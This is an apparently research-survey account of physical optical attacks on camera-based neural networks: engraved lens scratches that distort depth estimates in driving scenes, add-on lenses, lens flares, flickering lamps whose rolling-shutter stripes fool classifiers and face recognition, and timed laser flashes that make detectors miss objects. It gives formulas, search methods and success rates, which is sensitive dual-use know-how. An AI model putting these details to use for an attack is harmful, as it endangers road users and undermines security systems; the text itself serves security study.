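x · cos α + y · sin α = b

where α sets the line's direction and b its distance from the centre. Two numbers describe a scratch, and the main experiments used two scratches, so the search covers only four numbers.

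The next step is to project this line onto the picture. Its distance from the centre scales with S · f / (d · F), where S is the width of the scratched area, f the focal length, d the distance from scratch to lens and F the width of the sensor. The streak is centred on the point of the projected line closest to the light source. Suppose the scratch projects to a vertical line at column 800 of the picture, and a headlight appears at column 900, row 500. The streak is then centred at column 800, row 500. If the headlight moves down to row 550, the centre of the streak also moves to row 550 but stays in column 800. The streak can therefore follow a car only along the projected line.

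Its brightness depends on how far the light is from that line. The model multiplies it by

exp(−D² / 2σ²)

where D is the distance in pixels and σ sets how quickly the effect fades. At a distance of σ the streak keeps 61% of its strength, and at three times that distance about 1%.

The length comes from defocus. The camera focuses on the distant road, so a point on the scratch, just in front of the lens, spreads into a wide disc on the sensor. The diameter of the disc is

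c = A · |z_f − z_s| / |z_s|

where A is the width of the lens opening, z_f is the distance behind the lens at which the road comes into focus, and z_s is the distance at which the scratch would. He and colleagues use this diameter as the length of the streak, which makes it a fixed property of the camera.

The exact look of a streak also depends on the microscopic shape of the scratch, the lens coatings and the image signal processor, none of which an attacker is likely to know. He and colleagues settled for an approximation. They draw a thin bar of the right length and direction, blur it, and add it to the picture by screen blending:

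I′ = 1 − (1 − I) · (1 − M)

Here I is the original brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and M is the strength of the streak there. Unlike the alpha blending used for stickers, this can only brighten a pixel. If M is 0.5, the dark shadow under a car might go from 0.1 to 0.55 and the road beside it from 0.4 to 0.7. That halves the contrast at the edge where the car meets the ground, from 0.3 to 0.15. The streak also adds bright edges. He and colleagues list outlines, highlights and contact with the ground among the cues at risk, but they did not measure which of them accounts for the errors.

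### Choosing one scratch for a whole sequence

The scratch stays fixed while the target vehicle and its lights move through the picture, so He and colleagues optimised each pattern over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames showing the same vehicle. For a pattern θ, they minimise

(1/N) · Σ s · dᵢ(θ)

where N is the number of frames and dᵢ is the network's average distance estimate inside the vehicle's outline box in frame i. Setting s to +1 makes the vehicle seem nearer, and setting it to −1 makes it seem farther away.

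Gradients help little here because the simulated streak changes abruptly in places, for example where it runs off the edge of the picture. He and colleagues instead used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. It draws 20 random patterns around a starting guess, renders each one and ranks them by the network's estimates. It then moves the centre of the search towards the best patterns, adjusts the spread of new guesses to favour the directions that worked, and draws again. Five rounds make 100 trials. Two other gradient-free methods did about as well but needed 360 and 440 trials. A gradient-based method did worse even with 450.

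### Results on recorded driving scenes

The main test used 892 frames from 33 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with laser-measured distances. He and his colleagues marked the headlights and bright reflections by hand and added the streaks digitally. They attacked three depth networks, MonoDepth2, md4all and DCPI-Depth. The figures below are percentages of the true distance, and negative values mean the object appeared nearer.

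| Network | Time | Error without a scratch | Shift from random scratches | Shift when aiming nearer | Shift when aiming farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | +9.6 | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −11.2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | Day | +6.6 | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| md4all | Night | +13.9 | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.4 | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 |
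| DCPI-Depth | Night | +2.9 | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The headline figures of 32% and 36% are the largest entries in the last two columns. Across all six rows, the average shift is about 19% nearer and 16% farther. These shifts are measured from the network's estimate without the attack, which already contains some error. At night, md4all on average estimates that a car 20 metres away is at 22.8 metres, and the attack reduces this to 16.3 metres. The estimate moves by 6.5 metres but ends up only 3.7 metres short of the true distance.

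Random scratches changed apparent distances less than designed ones in every case, though sometimes only slightly less. With MonoDepth2 at night, random scratches made vehicles appear nearly 8% nearer, while patterns designed to make vehicles appear farther away shifted them by 8.5%. Ordinary lens damage may therefore already distort distance estimates at night.

More scratches make the attack stronger and the streaks more visible. For MonoDepth2 at night, one scratch made vehicles appear 23% nearer, and four made them appear 40% nearer.

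The effect was much smaller on 3D object detectors, which put a box around each vehicle in three-dimensional space and so estimate its distance. He and colleagues attacked three of them, FCOS3D, PGD and OVM3D, and penalised any pattern that made the target vanish, since the aim was to change its apparent distance. The largest average shifts were 7.5% nearer and 8.5% farther, both with OVM3D at night, and most were below 5%. In daylight, the detectors also missed 6% to 8% of the vehicles they had found in the clean pictures. He and colleagues think the streaks affect detectors less because these networks detect whole objects and have learned how large a car usually is.

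### New vehicles, other networks and imprecise scratches

The figures in the table come from the same frames used to optimise each scratch. A real attacker has to scratch the cover before knowing which vehicles the camera will film. He and colleagues therefore grouped the vehicles by distance and direction from the camera, optimised a pattern on some of the scenes in each group and tested it on the rest.

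The effect on new vehicles varied widely. Patterns designed to make md4all overestimate distances at night kept 90% of their effect, shifting the estimates by 28%. Those designed to make the same network underestimate distances by day kept 24%, a shift of under 4%. The shift was below 7% in seven of the twelve combinations of network, time of day and direction. The figures for new vehicles are a better guide than the headline numbers to what a scratch would do in traffic, but they apply only if the new vehicle appears at about the same distance and angle as the ones used in the design.

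A scratch designed for one depth network also changed the others' estimates, but not always in the intended direction. Patterns optimised on DCPI-Depth moved md4all's night-time estimates by up to 24%, and patterns optimised on md4all moved MonoDepth2's by up to 19%. For each pair of networks, He and colleagues report whichever of the two designs, nearer or farther, had the larger effect. In all of these transfers between depth networks, estimates from MonoDepth2 and md4all moved nearer, and those from DCPI-Depth moved farther. An attacker who guesses the wrong network could probably still cause an error, but might not be able to choose whether objects appear nearer or farther.

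Scratches designed using depth networks caused a different type of failure in 3D detectors. They barely changed the distances that the detectors reported, but they made the detectors miss between 13% and 52% of the vehicles. Missing a vehicle may be more dangerous than reporting it a metre too far away.

Someone engraving a cover by hand will miss the planned line slightly. In simulation with MonoDepth2, at least 76% of the effect remained when each scratch was rotated by 5 degrees. By day, a 20-degree error cut the apparent shift towards the camera from 20% to 13% and the shift away from it from 14% to 4%. Sliding the scratches sideways by a tenth of the range available to the search cut the daytime shift away from the camera to about 1%.

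### Scratched covers in front of real cameras

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two synchronised cameras one above the other, each behind a transparent cover. They engraved one cover with a pattern optimised on nuScenes and left the other clean. They had no laser measurements outdoors, so they used the clean camera's distance estimates as the reference.

They first kept a white SUV still and varied the angle of the light. By day, OVM3D's estimate shifted most at 15 and 45 degrees, by up to 10.7% towards the camera. At the other angles, the shift was close to the ordinary fluctuation between frames. At night, the estimate shifted 16.9% away from the camera at 15 degrees. With the headlights pointing straight at the cameras, the detector missed the SUV in every frame from the scratched camera, compared with 6.1% of frames from the clean one. High beams blinded both cameras,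 so the scratch made no difference in that case.

Next, the SUV drove towards the cameras. The scratches worked best when it was about 15 to 30 metres away. At around 20 metres by day, md4all's estimate rose from about 20 to 26 metres. At night the estimate fell instead, and the error was larger. The physical shifts were about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres by night, according to He and colleagues. Acrylic and glass covers produced broadly similar curves, but glass had the stronger effect at night.

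In a control test with the SUV's lights off, the scratched cover changed md4all's average estimate by 0.1% and OVM3D's by 1.6%, which supports the claim that the scratch has almost no effect without a bright light source. In a second control, with clean covers on both cameras at night, their estimates still differed by 3.3% for md4all and 5.7% for OVM3D, probably because the cameras captured the headlights from slightly different positions. That difference may account for part of the night-time shift towards the camera.

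Neither control shows what an arbitrary scratch would have done outdoors. The best physical evidence that the design matters comes from daytime tests on OVM3D, in which He and colleagues engraved one pattern to make the SUV appear nearer and another to make it appear farther away. Each moved the distance estimate in the intended direction.

A second camera did not necessarily help either. He and colleagues put a scratched glass cover over one side of a commercial stereo camera, which calculates distance by comparing two views. In the area of the streak, the camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away.

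### When the scratch has no effect

The scratch works only when a small, bright light is close to its projected line and the resulting streak falls on the target. A car with its lights off at dusk, or one in the wrong part of the picture, would not trigger it. Too many lights also stop it from working, because their streaks cover the target and obscure the designed pattern. But these conditions don't have to last, and the scratch remains for as long as the cover does, so each suitable encounter can produce another error.

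The attacker also needs to know the camera fairly well. A 3% error in the focal length changes the predicted length of the streak by about 6%, and a 2-millimetre error in the gap between the scratch and the lens changes it by 13%. He et al. tested only covers mounted directly in front of a camera. Many cars' forward cameras sit behind the windscreen, where the distance to the glass, its curvature and its coatings could change the streak. Nobody has shown that the attack works there.

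### Changing the apparent size with an extra lens

A more direct way to change how far away objects appear is to make everything look larger or smaller. In *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) did this by holding a lens a few centimetres in front of the camera, a method they call LensAttack. A concave lens shrinks objects, which should make them seem farther away, and a convex lens held close to the camera enlarges them. The attacker needs no knowledge of the depth-estimation network.

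The prediction is based on the apparent-size formula. If an object's image shrinks to a fraction k of its usual size, the estimated distance should grow from Z to Z/k. To find k, Zhou and colleagues trace the light through both lenses. A concave lens of focal length F forms an upright image of an object at distance D. The image is F / (D + F) times the object's size and appears D · F / (D + F) from the lens, on the same side as the object. The camera then photographs this image.

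A concave lens with a focal length of 50 centimetres is held 12 centimetres in front of the camera, and a car is 12 metres from the lens. The lens forms a miniature image of the car, one twenty-fifth (0.5/12.5) of its size, 48 centimetres beyond the lens and so 60 centimetres from the camera. An object's size on the sensor is proportional to its real size divided by the difference between its distance from the camera and the camera's focal length, which Zhou and colleagues take as 2.6 centimetres. With distances in metres, this gives 0.04/0.574 = 0.0697 for the miniature and 1/12.094 = 0.0827 for the car seen directly. The car therefore appears at 84% of its normal size, and the network should estimate its distance as about 14.2 metres.

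With a phone camera, the lens increased the MonoDepth2 network's estimate of the car's distance from 12.67 metres to 14.49, close to the prediction. With a camera mounted on a test vehicle, the estimate fell from 11.67 metres to 10.64, even though the lens should have made the car seem farther away.

Zhou and colleagues report average errors of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones in their physical tests. These errors measure how far the network's estimate was from the distance that the lens formula predicted, so a lower error is better for the attacker. But a low error doesn't necessarily mean a strong attack, because a lens predicted to change very little can also produce a low error. With no lens, the network's estimates were off by nearly 8% on average across the same distances and cameras, and several of the concave lenses had predicted effects smaller than that.

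A convex lens with a focal length of 50 centimetres, placed 12 centimetres from the camera, reduced the estimated distance to the car at 12 metres by about 3.6 metres on the vehicle camera and 2.8 metres on the phone. Stronger lenses blurred the picture, because the added lens changes where the light comes into focus while the rest of the scene stays as it was. In one such case, the network placed a car at 15.59 metres when it should have placed it at 1.74. Blur sometimes kept the object detector from finding the car, and Zhou and colleagues left those cases out of the 29.84%.

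Even in their simulations, which had no blur, the size formula predicted poorly when only part of the picture was resized. When they shrank a circular patch containing a car to 0.6 times its size, MonoDepth2's estimate rose only from 13.97 to 14.78 metres, whereas the formula gives 23.3. Enlarging the whole picture by the equivalent of 1.25 times magnification reduced the estimate from 21.08 to 16.44 metres, much closer to the formula's 16.9. Van Dijk and de Croon's experiments suggest a reason. Enlarging the whole picture changes both the car's size and the position of its tyres relative to the horizon, but shrinking a patch around the car moves the tyres proportionally less. A network that relies mostly on the tyres' position would therefore react weakly to the patch.

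In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), an extended version of the work, Zhou, Yan and colleagues searched for the focal length that would change the target's estimated distance most while disturbing the rest of the picture least. They measured the change in disparity, a value inversely proportional to distance. The best of nine simulated convex lenses changed MonoDepth2's disparity by 38%, compared with 17% for a lens chosen at random. They ran this search only in simulation, with an invented blur scale, because they could not match the blur of real lenses.

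An extra lens works without headlights or sunlight, but Zhou and colleagues call their prototype noticeable, particularly in front of a forward-facing camera. According to He and colleagues, LensAttack achieved a physical shift of 2.7 metres, less than their own scratches did, although the two groups used different networks, cameras and methods of averaging. Magnification can also disrupt recognition. *Adversarial Zoom Lens* (2022) describes an earlier attack of this kind, physically tested only on a phone camera.

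### Adversarial lens flares

Even in an undamaged lens, some light from a strong source bounces between the glass surfaces and reaches the sensor in the wrong place, where it appears as a flare or a faint "ghost" of the source. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) used a projector as the source, so the ghost carried a pattern designed to fool an image classifier. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes how such projections, with the help of the camera's automatic exposure, can make nonexistent objects appear in the image or change how real ones look.

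He and colleagues consider a 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues the closest to their own in mechanism. In that attack, a computer selects a ready-made flare and calculates where it should fall on a traffic sign to make a network mislabel the sign, whereas SLASH targets distance. Flares also require the attacker to control a light while the camera is recording, but they leave no mark on the lens to find afterwards.

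## How does flickering light make a network misclassify an object?

Flickering light can make a network misclassify an object by putting coloured stripes across the camera's picture of it, while people nearby see only a lamp. Sayles and colleagues lit a coffee mug this way and photographed it from many angles with a phone. An ImageNet classifier labelled it "perfume" in 84% of 167 pictures. The attack needs a short exposure, and in their tests it stopped working when each row of pixels collected light for longer than 1/250 of a second. Other researchers have used stripes to make face recognition systems miss a face or mistake one person for another.

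### How flicker turns into stripes

The eye averages light over a much longer time than a row of pixels does. Most people stop noticing flicker at around 70 cycles per second, so a lamp that switches on and off hundreds of times a second looks steady but leaves bright and dark rows in a rolling-shutter picture.

Sayles and colleagues turned this into an equation for the whole picture. Let f(t) be the brightness of the lamp at time t, from 0 when it is off to 1 when it is fully on. The scene also receives ordinary light of constant strength a, and the lamp adds at most b. If s(x, y) is the share of light that the scene reflects towards the pixel in column x and row y, and ρ is the sensor's gain, the pixel records

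i(x, y) = ρ · s(x, y) · ∫ [a + b · f(t)] dt

where the integral runs over the exposure of row y, from its start at t_y to t_y + tₑ. The ordinary light doesn't change during that time, so its part of the integral is just a · tₑ. For the lamp's part, define the average brightness of the lamp while row y was exposed:

g(y) = (1/tₑ) · ∫ f(t) dt

The pixel value then splits into two pieces, ρ · s · a · tₑ and ρ · s · b · tₑ · g(y). The first is the picture the camera would take with the lamp off. The second is the picture it would take with only the lamp, fully on, multiplied by g(y). So

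I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_lamp(x, y) · g(y)

The flicker only sets g(y), one number between 0 and 1 for each row. A lamp with separate red, green and blue elements gives the attacker three numbers per row, one for each colour. Every pixel in a row gets the same numbers, so the stripes run straight across the picture. Because g(y) multiplies the lamp-lit picture, the stripes are strong on a pale mug close to the lamp and weak on anything dark or far away.

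### Why long exposures wash the stripes out

The phone that Sayles and colleagues used reads its rows about 10 microseconds apart. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second (500 microseconds), g(y) averages the lamp's signal over the time it takes to read about 50 rows. At 1/250 of a second, that rises to about 400 rows.

Suppose the lamp alternates between half a millisecond on and half a millisecond off. With an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, some rows are exposed only while the lamp is on and others only while it is off, so g ranges from 0 to 1. With an exposure of 1/250 of a second, every row's exposure covers exactly four cycles, so g is 0.5 everywhere. The table uses a pixel with a value of 85 when the lamp is off and 160 when it is fully on, on a scale that runs to 255. Sayles and colleagues used these average values in their simulations.

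| Exposure | Rows read during one exposure | Range of g | Range of pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 50 | 0 to 1 | 85 to 160 |
| 1/750 s | 133 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 120 to 138 |
| 1/250 s | 400 | 0.5 | 129 |

(The last column isn't quite a straight mixture of 85 and 160. The equation describes amounts of light, whereas the finished pixel values have been through the ISP, which compresses the brightness range. Sayles and colleagues handle this by raising the pixel values to the power 2.2, doing the mixing, and then reversing the first step, and the table does the same.)

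An attacker could make the lamp flicker more slowly to suit a longer exposure. If it were on for 4 milliseconds and off for 4, g would again swing from 0 to 1 with an exposure of 1/250 of a second. But each cycle would then span 800 of the picture's 3,024 rows, so the picture would fit fewer than four soft-edged bands, and the attacker could not make many different patterns with them.

### Searching for a signal that fools the classifier

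Sayles and colleagues wanted to make a classifier give a specific wrong answer, not just lower its confidence, as random stripes might. They worked in the white-box setting and used a computer to search for a light signal that would produce that answer.

To start the search, the attacker photographs the object twice, once in ordinary light and once with the lamp fully on as well. The attacker can't switch off the ordinary light to photograph the object under the lamp alone, so they subtract the first picture from the second to get I_lamp. The computer can then simulate the striped picture for any signal without running the lamp.

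The signal is a list of brightness values. Changing the brightness faster than the camera moves from row to row would not help, because the sensor would average out the changes. The phone's pictures also shrink to a twelfth of their height before they reach the classifier, so twelve sensor rows become one. That leaves 257 brightness values for each colour, or 771 in all, to cover the time the camera takes to capture one picture, after which the signal repeats.

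Each brightness value has to stay between 0 and 1, but a method that repeatedly adjusts numbers up and down could push it outside that range. Sayles and colleagues therefore let the computer adjust an unrestricted number v and set the brightness to ½ · (tanh(v) + 1). The lamp is at half brightness when v is 0 and at 98% when v is 2, and no value of v can take it past 100%.

A bigger problem is that the attacker doesn't know when the camera will start its exposure. If it starts a few milliseconds later than expected, all the stripes move up the picture, and those that leave at the top reappear at the bottom. A dark band meant for the rim of the mug might land on the table. The camera may also be nearer, farther away or tilted. This matters more than it would with a sticker on the mug, because the stripes stay aligned with the sensor's rows even when the mug appears rotated. The attacker can't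 be sure of the colours either, because red light from the lamp also registers slightly in the green and blue pixels, and the camera applies its own colour correction.

Expectation over transformation deals with all of this at once. The computer looks for the signal f that minimises the average of

J( M( C( T(I_amb) + T(I_lamp) · g(y + δ) ) ), k )

Here M is the classifier, k is the label the attacker wants, and J is large when M gives that label a low probability. Each round of the search uses new random values for the other three symbols. δ shifts the stripes by any number of rows, with the pattern wrapping around. T changes the view of the object, and C distorts the colours.

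Sayles and colleagues' supplementary material gives the ranges for the random changes. The object can turn through any angle, appear mirrored, move up to 70% of the way from the centre of the picture to its edge, and grow to one and a half times its size. The ordinary light varies by 20% either way. Each colour channel is multiplied by a number between 0.7 and 1.3, then shifted up or down by as much as 0.2.

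When the search had to cover a much wider range of lighting, it no longer found a signal that worked. Sayles and colleagues instead prepared a separate signal for each level of ordinary light and each common exposure time, then chose between them during the attack. A sticker can't be changed like this, but the method requires the attacker to measure the light in the room and know roughly what exposure the camera will use.

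### Why only some wrong answers are within reach

Each stripe has one colour along its whole length, and the object still shows through it. This limits the possible patterns, so the search usually can't find one that makes the network classify the object as whatever class the attacker chooses. Sayles and colleagues found that some classes were much easier to reach than others, and they call the easier ones affinity targets.

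To choose the target labels, the researchers first ran a short search without a target, which only pushed the classifier away from the right answer. They ranked the wrong labels by how much confidence each had gained, removed near-synonyms of the right answer (such as "cup" for a coffee mug), and ran the full search on the top ten that remained. Because this method favours labels the classifier was already moving towards, the success rates below are weak evidence of how well the attack works on labels picked in advance.

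The simulations tested the attack on ResNet-101, a larger version of the ResNet-50 classifier from the lens-sticker experiments. Each success rate is the share of pictures that the classifier gave the chosen wrong label, over 200 random views and every possible shift of the stripes. The main paper reports three target labels per object, with success rates from 99% for a coffee mug labelled "perfume" to 35% for a rifle labelled "binoculars". The supplementary material lists seven per object, some with much lower success rates.

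| Object | Easiest of the seven targets | Hardest of the seven targets | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | Perfume, 99% | Pill bottle, 23% | 84% |
| Teddy bear | Tennis ball, 92% | Wooden spoon, 62% | 72% |
| Street sign | Monitor and park bench, 99% | Bubble, 26% | 62% |
| Soccer ball | Pinwheel, 96% | Thimble, 10% | 53% |
| Rifle | Bow, 76% | Space bar, 17% | 51% |

The average success rate over all 35 pairs is 64%. For the street sign, two targets work almost every time and a third works in 84% of pictures, but the other four work in less than 50%. An attacker who only wants the sign to go unrecognised could choose the best target, but one who needs it to be classified as a particular object would probably fail.

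These figures are for variations on a picture the signal was designed for, and the search and the test drew their views from the same ranges. The mug signal probably won't do as well on a mug of another shape or colour, but the attacker may not need it to, since the lamp stands next to one known object.

### Tests with a real lamp and camera

For the physical tests, Sayles and colleagues played the signals through coloured LEDs and photographed the objects with the phone. They first took pictures under similar light and at the same exposure, but without the attack signal. The classifier got all of these right, with an average confidence of 68%, so the flicker probably caused the errors that followed.

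At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 pictures taken from different angles and distances (a caption in the paper gives 86%). At 1/750 of a second, with a signal designed for that exposure, it made the same mistake in 72% of 194 pictures. Its average confidence in the wrong answer was about 70% in both cases, slightly higher than its confidence in the right answer without the attack. It labelled a second object "whistle" in 79% of pictures.

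In a separate series of tests, only the exposure changed. The attack succeeded about 94% of the time at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, became less reliable as the exposure grew, and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. The success rate at the same exposure was only 72% in the other test, probably because the camera moved more. The 72% figure is the better estimate for a camera that an attacker can't position.

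The mug and the perfume label were the easiest pair in the simulations, where the attack succeeded 99% of the time. With a real lamp, the success rate fell to 84%. If it falls as much for harder pairs, many of them would work less than half the time, but Sayles and colleagues don't report physical tests for those pairs. They used one phone camera and one classifier, and did not test an object detector.

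The attack also gets weaker as the room gets brighter. If the lamp, fully on, supplies half of the light on the object, the brightest rows receive twice as much light as the darkest. If it supplies a tenth, the brightest rows receive only 11% more. A dim room makes the stripes stronger, but a camera with automatic exposure exposes for longer in a dim room, which blurs them. Sayles and colleagues avoided this conflict by setting the exposure themselves. A very bright lamp would help with both problems, since it outshines the ordinary light and makes the camera shorten its exposure.

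They expect the attack to be most useful indoors. Their example is an attacker who takes over a smart bulb in a home to get past a security camera or a doorbell's face recognition. In simulation, the attack is reliable only when the object fills more than about a tenth of the picture, so it suits a doorbell better than a camera watching a large room.

Other lamps could disrupt the attack. Bulbs that run on mains electricity also flicker, and Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *BurstDeflicker* how this flicker leaves dark bands in short-exposure pictures and interferes with object detection and tracking. Sayles and colleagues say they could add this flicker to their equation as another random condition, but they did not test it.

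In video, the stripes roll through the picture unless the lamp's cycle matches the camera's, and the network's label may change from one frame to the next. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that a car could treat an unstable label as a malfunction, so its road tests depend on keeping the stripes still.

### Can people see the flicker?

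Sayles and colleagues call their perturbations invisible, but they don't report any tests with human observers. Such tests would have been worthwhile, because the light could visibly flicker. The lamp's brightness changes about every 120 microseconds, which is too fast for anyone to notice, but the whole pattern lasts about 31 milliseconds and so repeats 32 times a second. If the first half of the pattern is brighter than the second, the light in the room rises and falls at that rate, well below the roughly 70 times a second at which flicker disappears. The search doesn't prevent this, because Sayles and colleagues assumed that fast flicker would be invisible however strong it was, and so put no limit on the pattern's strength.

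*Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that these attacks have to light the whole scene, and that an observer can see the lamp shining even if its light seems steady. Its own attack aims brief laser pulses straight at the camera, which takes much less light. A visible lamp matters little in a living room, where nobody is surprised to see one on, but it might matter at the side of a dark road.

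### Stripes planted when a face is enrolled

Face recognition systems store a picture of each person for later comparison, and an attacker can use flickering light to alter that picture. In *Light Can Hack Your Face!* (2020), Haoliang Li, Yufei Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who installs a flickering lamp in the room where the victim registers, which puts stripes in the stored picture. The attacker later stands under a similar lamp, and the system compares this new striped image with the victim's.

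In some systems, a classifier picks a name from a list of registered people, and the operator retrains it when someone joins. The striped pictures become training data, correctly labelled with the victim's name, so the classifier learns to associate the stripes with that person without the attacker directly altering the data or its labels. Researchers call this a backdoor, a hidden response that a network gives only when a certain pattern appears.

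The other kind of face recognition system verifies that a person is who they claim to be, and needs no retraining. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system accepts the person if the new list is close enough to the stored one. If the attacker's face is x_a, the victim's is x_v and the stripes add a pattern Δ, the attack succeeds when the network's output for x_a + Δ is close to its output for x_v + Δ. Both faces then share the stripes. Haoliang Li and colleagues chose stripes because the first layers of image networks respond mostly to edges and colours, and coloured stripes contain plenty of both.

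Their stripes are much simpler than those of Sayles and colleagues, because the lamp just switches on and off at a regular rate. For plain stripes, the search sets only that rate and the share of time the lamp is on. For multicoloured stripes, it sets six numbers, which cover the rate for each of three colours and their timing relative to one another. Each colour is on for the same share of the time so that the light doesn't look tinted. The search uses CMA-ES, the evolutionary method used to design the lens scratches. It counts the pairs of different people that a network accepts as the same person, including only pairs where the system can still find a face in both pictures. This is a black-box attack, since the search uses no information from the network except whether it accepted each pair.

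In simulated tests on the classifier, Haoliang Li and colleagues registered 105 public figures, one of whom, the victim, had 20 striped pictures in the training data. They then showed the retrained network striped pictures of 95 other people. With three attempts allowed per person, the network mistook them for the victim 76.6% of the time with plain stripes and 88.6% with multicoloured ones. With 1,283 registered people from another collection, the figures were 72.9% and 86.0%. The network still recognised the victim in at least 92% of pictures taken in ordinary light, so the victim would have little reason to report a problem.

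For verification they tested a research network called SphereFace and two commercial services, again by simulation and with up to three attempts.

| System | Success with plain stripes | Success with multicoloured stripes |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 34% | 82% |
| Baidu | 17% | 88% |
| Clarify | 65% | 85% |

Haoliang Li and colleagues designed the stripes using only SphereFace, but the multicoloured ones also worked remarkably well on the other two networks. The simulated exposure was 1/200 of a second, longer than the limit that Sayles and colleagues found. Broad, regular bands from a slower lamp remain visible at that exposure, and they are apparently enough here because the two pictures only have to resemble each other. When Li and colleagues erased the stripes from the background but kept them on the face, the success rate barely changed, from 85.5% to 84.8%.

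The attack succeeded far less often with real lamps. Five volunteers, who form ten pairs, tried it with two phones that set their own exposure. Attempts to pass as someone else succeeded for one to four of the ten pairs (10% to 40%), depending on the phone, the face-recognition system and the stripes. Without stripes, none succeeded. The lamp was about half a metre from the phone in these tests. In a further test with one phone and SphereFace, the attack succeeded 20% of the time at one metre and never at a metre and a half.

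Haoliang Li and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap, including sensor noise and differences between the volunteers' faces and those in the photographs used for the search. The most convincing is automatic exposure, which can change the width, strength and colour of the stripes between the two pictures. The attack relies on the stripes being alike in both. Several members of the group later presented a version of the attack in *Clean-Label Attack on Face Authentication Systems Through Rolling Shutter Mechanism* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports that it worked on several recognition models and on verification services from large technology companies.

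### Hiding a face or making two people match

Other attacks use plain white light and adjust the width of the stripes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *An Illumination Modulation-Based Adversarial Attack Against Automated Face Recognition System*, and Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*.

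Wide dark stripes stop the system from finding a face. According to Fang and colleagues, the stripes only need to black out a quarter to a third of the area around the eyes, nose and mouth, because detectors look for these features together. For even wider stripes, the lamp would have to stay off longer, and people would eventually notice the flicker.

Researchers photographed three volunteers under light flickering at six different rates, taking 100 pictures of each person at each rate. In normal light, the face detectors MTCNN, RetinaFace and Dlib had all found every face. Under the flickering light, MTCNN and RetinaFace missed every face, and Dlib missed between 93% and 98%. Turning the camera so that the stripes crossed the face at a slant made Dlib miss every face too, probably because a slanted stripe touches more of the features.

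Narrow stripes leave the face detectable but add false contours, which can make two people look alike to a network. At one stripe width, three verification networks accepted different volunteers as the same person every time. With narrower stripes, the false-match rate stayed at 100% for FaceNet but dropped to 89% for Dlib and 69% for ArcFace.

These rates are much higher than the 10% to 40% in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, but the conditions were also much easier. Fang and colleagues fixed the exposure at 1/4000 of a second, sixteen times shorter than the one at which the mug attack failed, so the stripes were sharp and looked the same in every picture. The faces were between 18 and 28 centimetres from the camera. The matching test involved only three people, all aged 20 to 22, so its 100% rate is weak evidence of how often strangers in a large database would match.

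An attacker who wants to hide a face only needs the lamp to be running when the camera takes its picture. Passing as someone else also requires stripes in the stored picture, so Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the lighting when the victim registers. They report that the stripes still appeared and the attack still worked with daylight from a window and an additional ordinary lamp, but they give no success rates for that test.

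## What can a light aimed at the camera do without knowing its timing?

A flickering light aimed at a camera can make an object detector miss many of the objects in the camera's pictures, even if the attacker doesn't know when each exposure starts. In simulations by Köhler and colleagues, bands of laser light made a fast detector miss up to 90% of the objects it had found in the clean pictures. However, the attacker can't choose which objects the detector misses. The bands also weaken in strong sunlight and run together in dim light.

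Unlike the lamp that Sayles and colleagues pointed at an object, a laser aimed at the lens adds light to every row being exposed at that moment, whatever the scene contains. An attacker without access to the video has to plan the flashes in advance, using the camera's specifications or experiments on another camera of the same model.

### How many rows one flash reaches

The width of a band depends on the exposure time tₑ, the row readout time tᵣ and the time t_on for which the laser stays on. Suppose the laser comes on a short time o after the latest row started collecting light. Several earlier rows are still collecting too. The flash catches ⌈(tₑ − o)/tᵣ⌉ rows that have already started, where the brackets mean rounding up. Another ⌈(t_on + o)/tᵣ⌉ − 1 rows start while the laser is on. The total is

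N = ⌈(tₑ − o)/tᵣ⌉ + ⌈(t_on + o)/tᵣ⌉ − 1

The attacker doesn't know o, but it always lies between 0 and tᵣ. It can lower the first rounded number by at most one and raise the second by at most one, so N has to lie between

N_min = ⌈tₑ/tᵣ⌉ + ⌈t_on/tᵣ⌉ − 2

N_max = ⌈tₑ/tᵣ⌉ + ⌈t_on/tᵣ⌉

An attacker who doesn't know the timing can therefore still predict a band's width to within two rows, though not its position.

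Köhler and colleagues used a surveillance camera made by Axis for most of their experiments. It takes 25 pictures a second, and they worked out that its sensor reads 2,160 rows for each picture, although only 1,080 of them appear in the video. That gives a row readout time of 18.5 microseconds. With an exposure of 200 microseconds and a flash of 533, tₑ/tᵣ is 10.8 and t_on/tᵣ is 28.8, which round up to 11 and 29. The flash therefore hits between 38 and 40 rows, or just under 4% of the picture's height. (With these particular values no offset actually gives 38, so the number is always 39 or 40.)

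The researchers checked the formula by fixing the exposure time on the Axis camera and on a webcam, recording the laser in near darkness and counting the lit rows. The counts closely matched the predictions. The formula also predicts that even the shortest possible flash lights about 11 rows on the Axis camera at a 200-microsecond exposure, and about 54 on the webcam at the longest exposure they tested.

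In a real attack, the camera sets its own exposure and the attacker has to estimate it. Köhler and colleagues estimate it by dividing the amount of light the camera needs, which some data sheets give, by the brightness of the surroundings. A wrong estimate matters most for very short flashes, because the exposure then determines nearly the whole width of the band. If the attacker expects an exposure of 32 microseconds but it is really 200, a 533-microsecond flash makes a band about 1.3 times as wide as planned, and a flash of about one microsecond makes one six times as wide.

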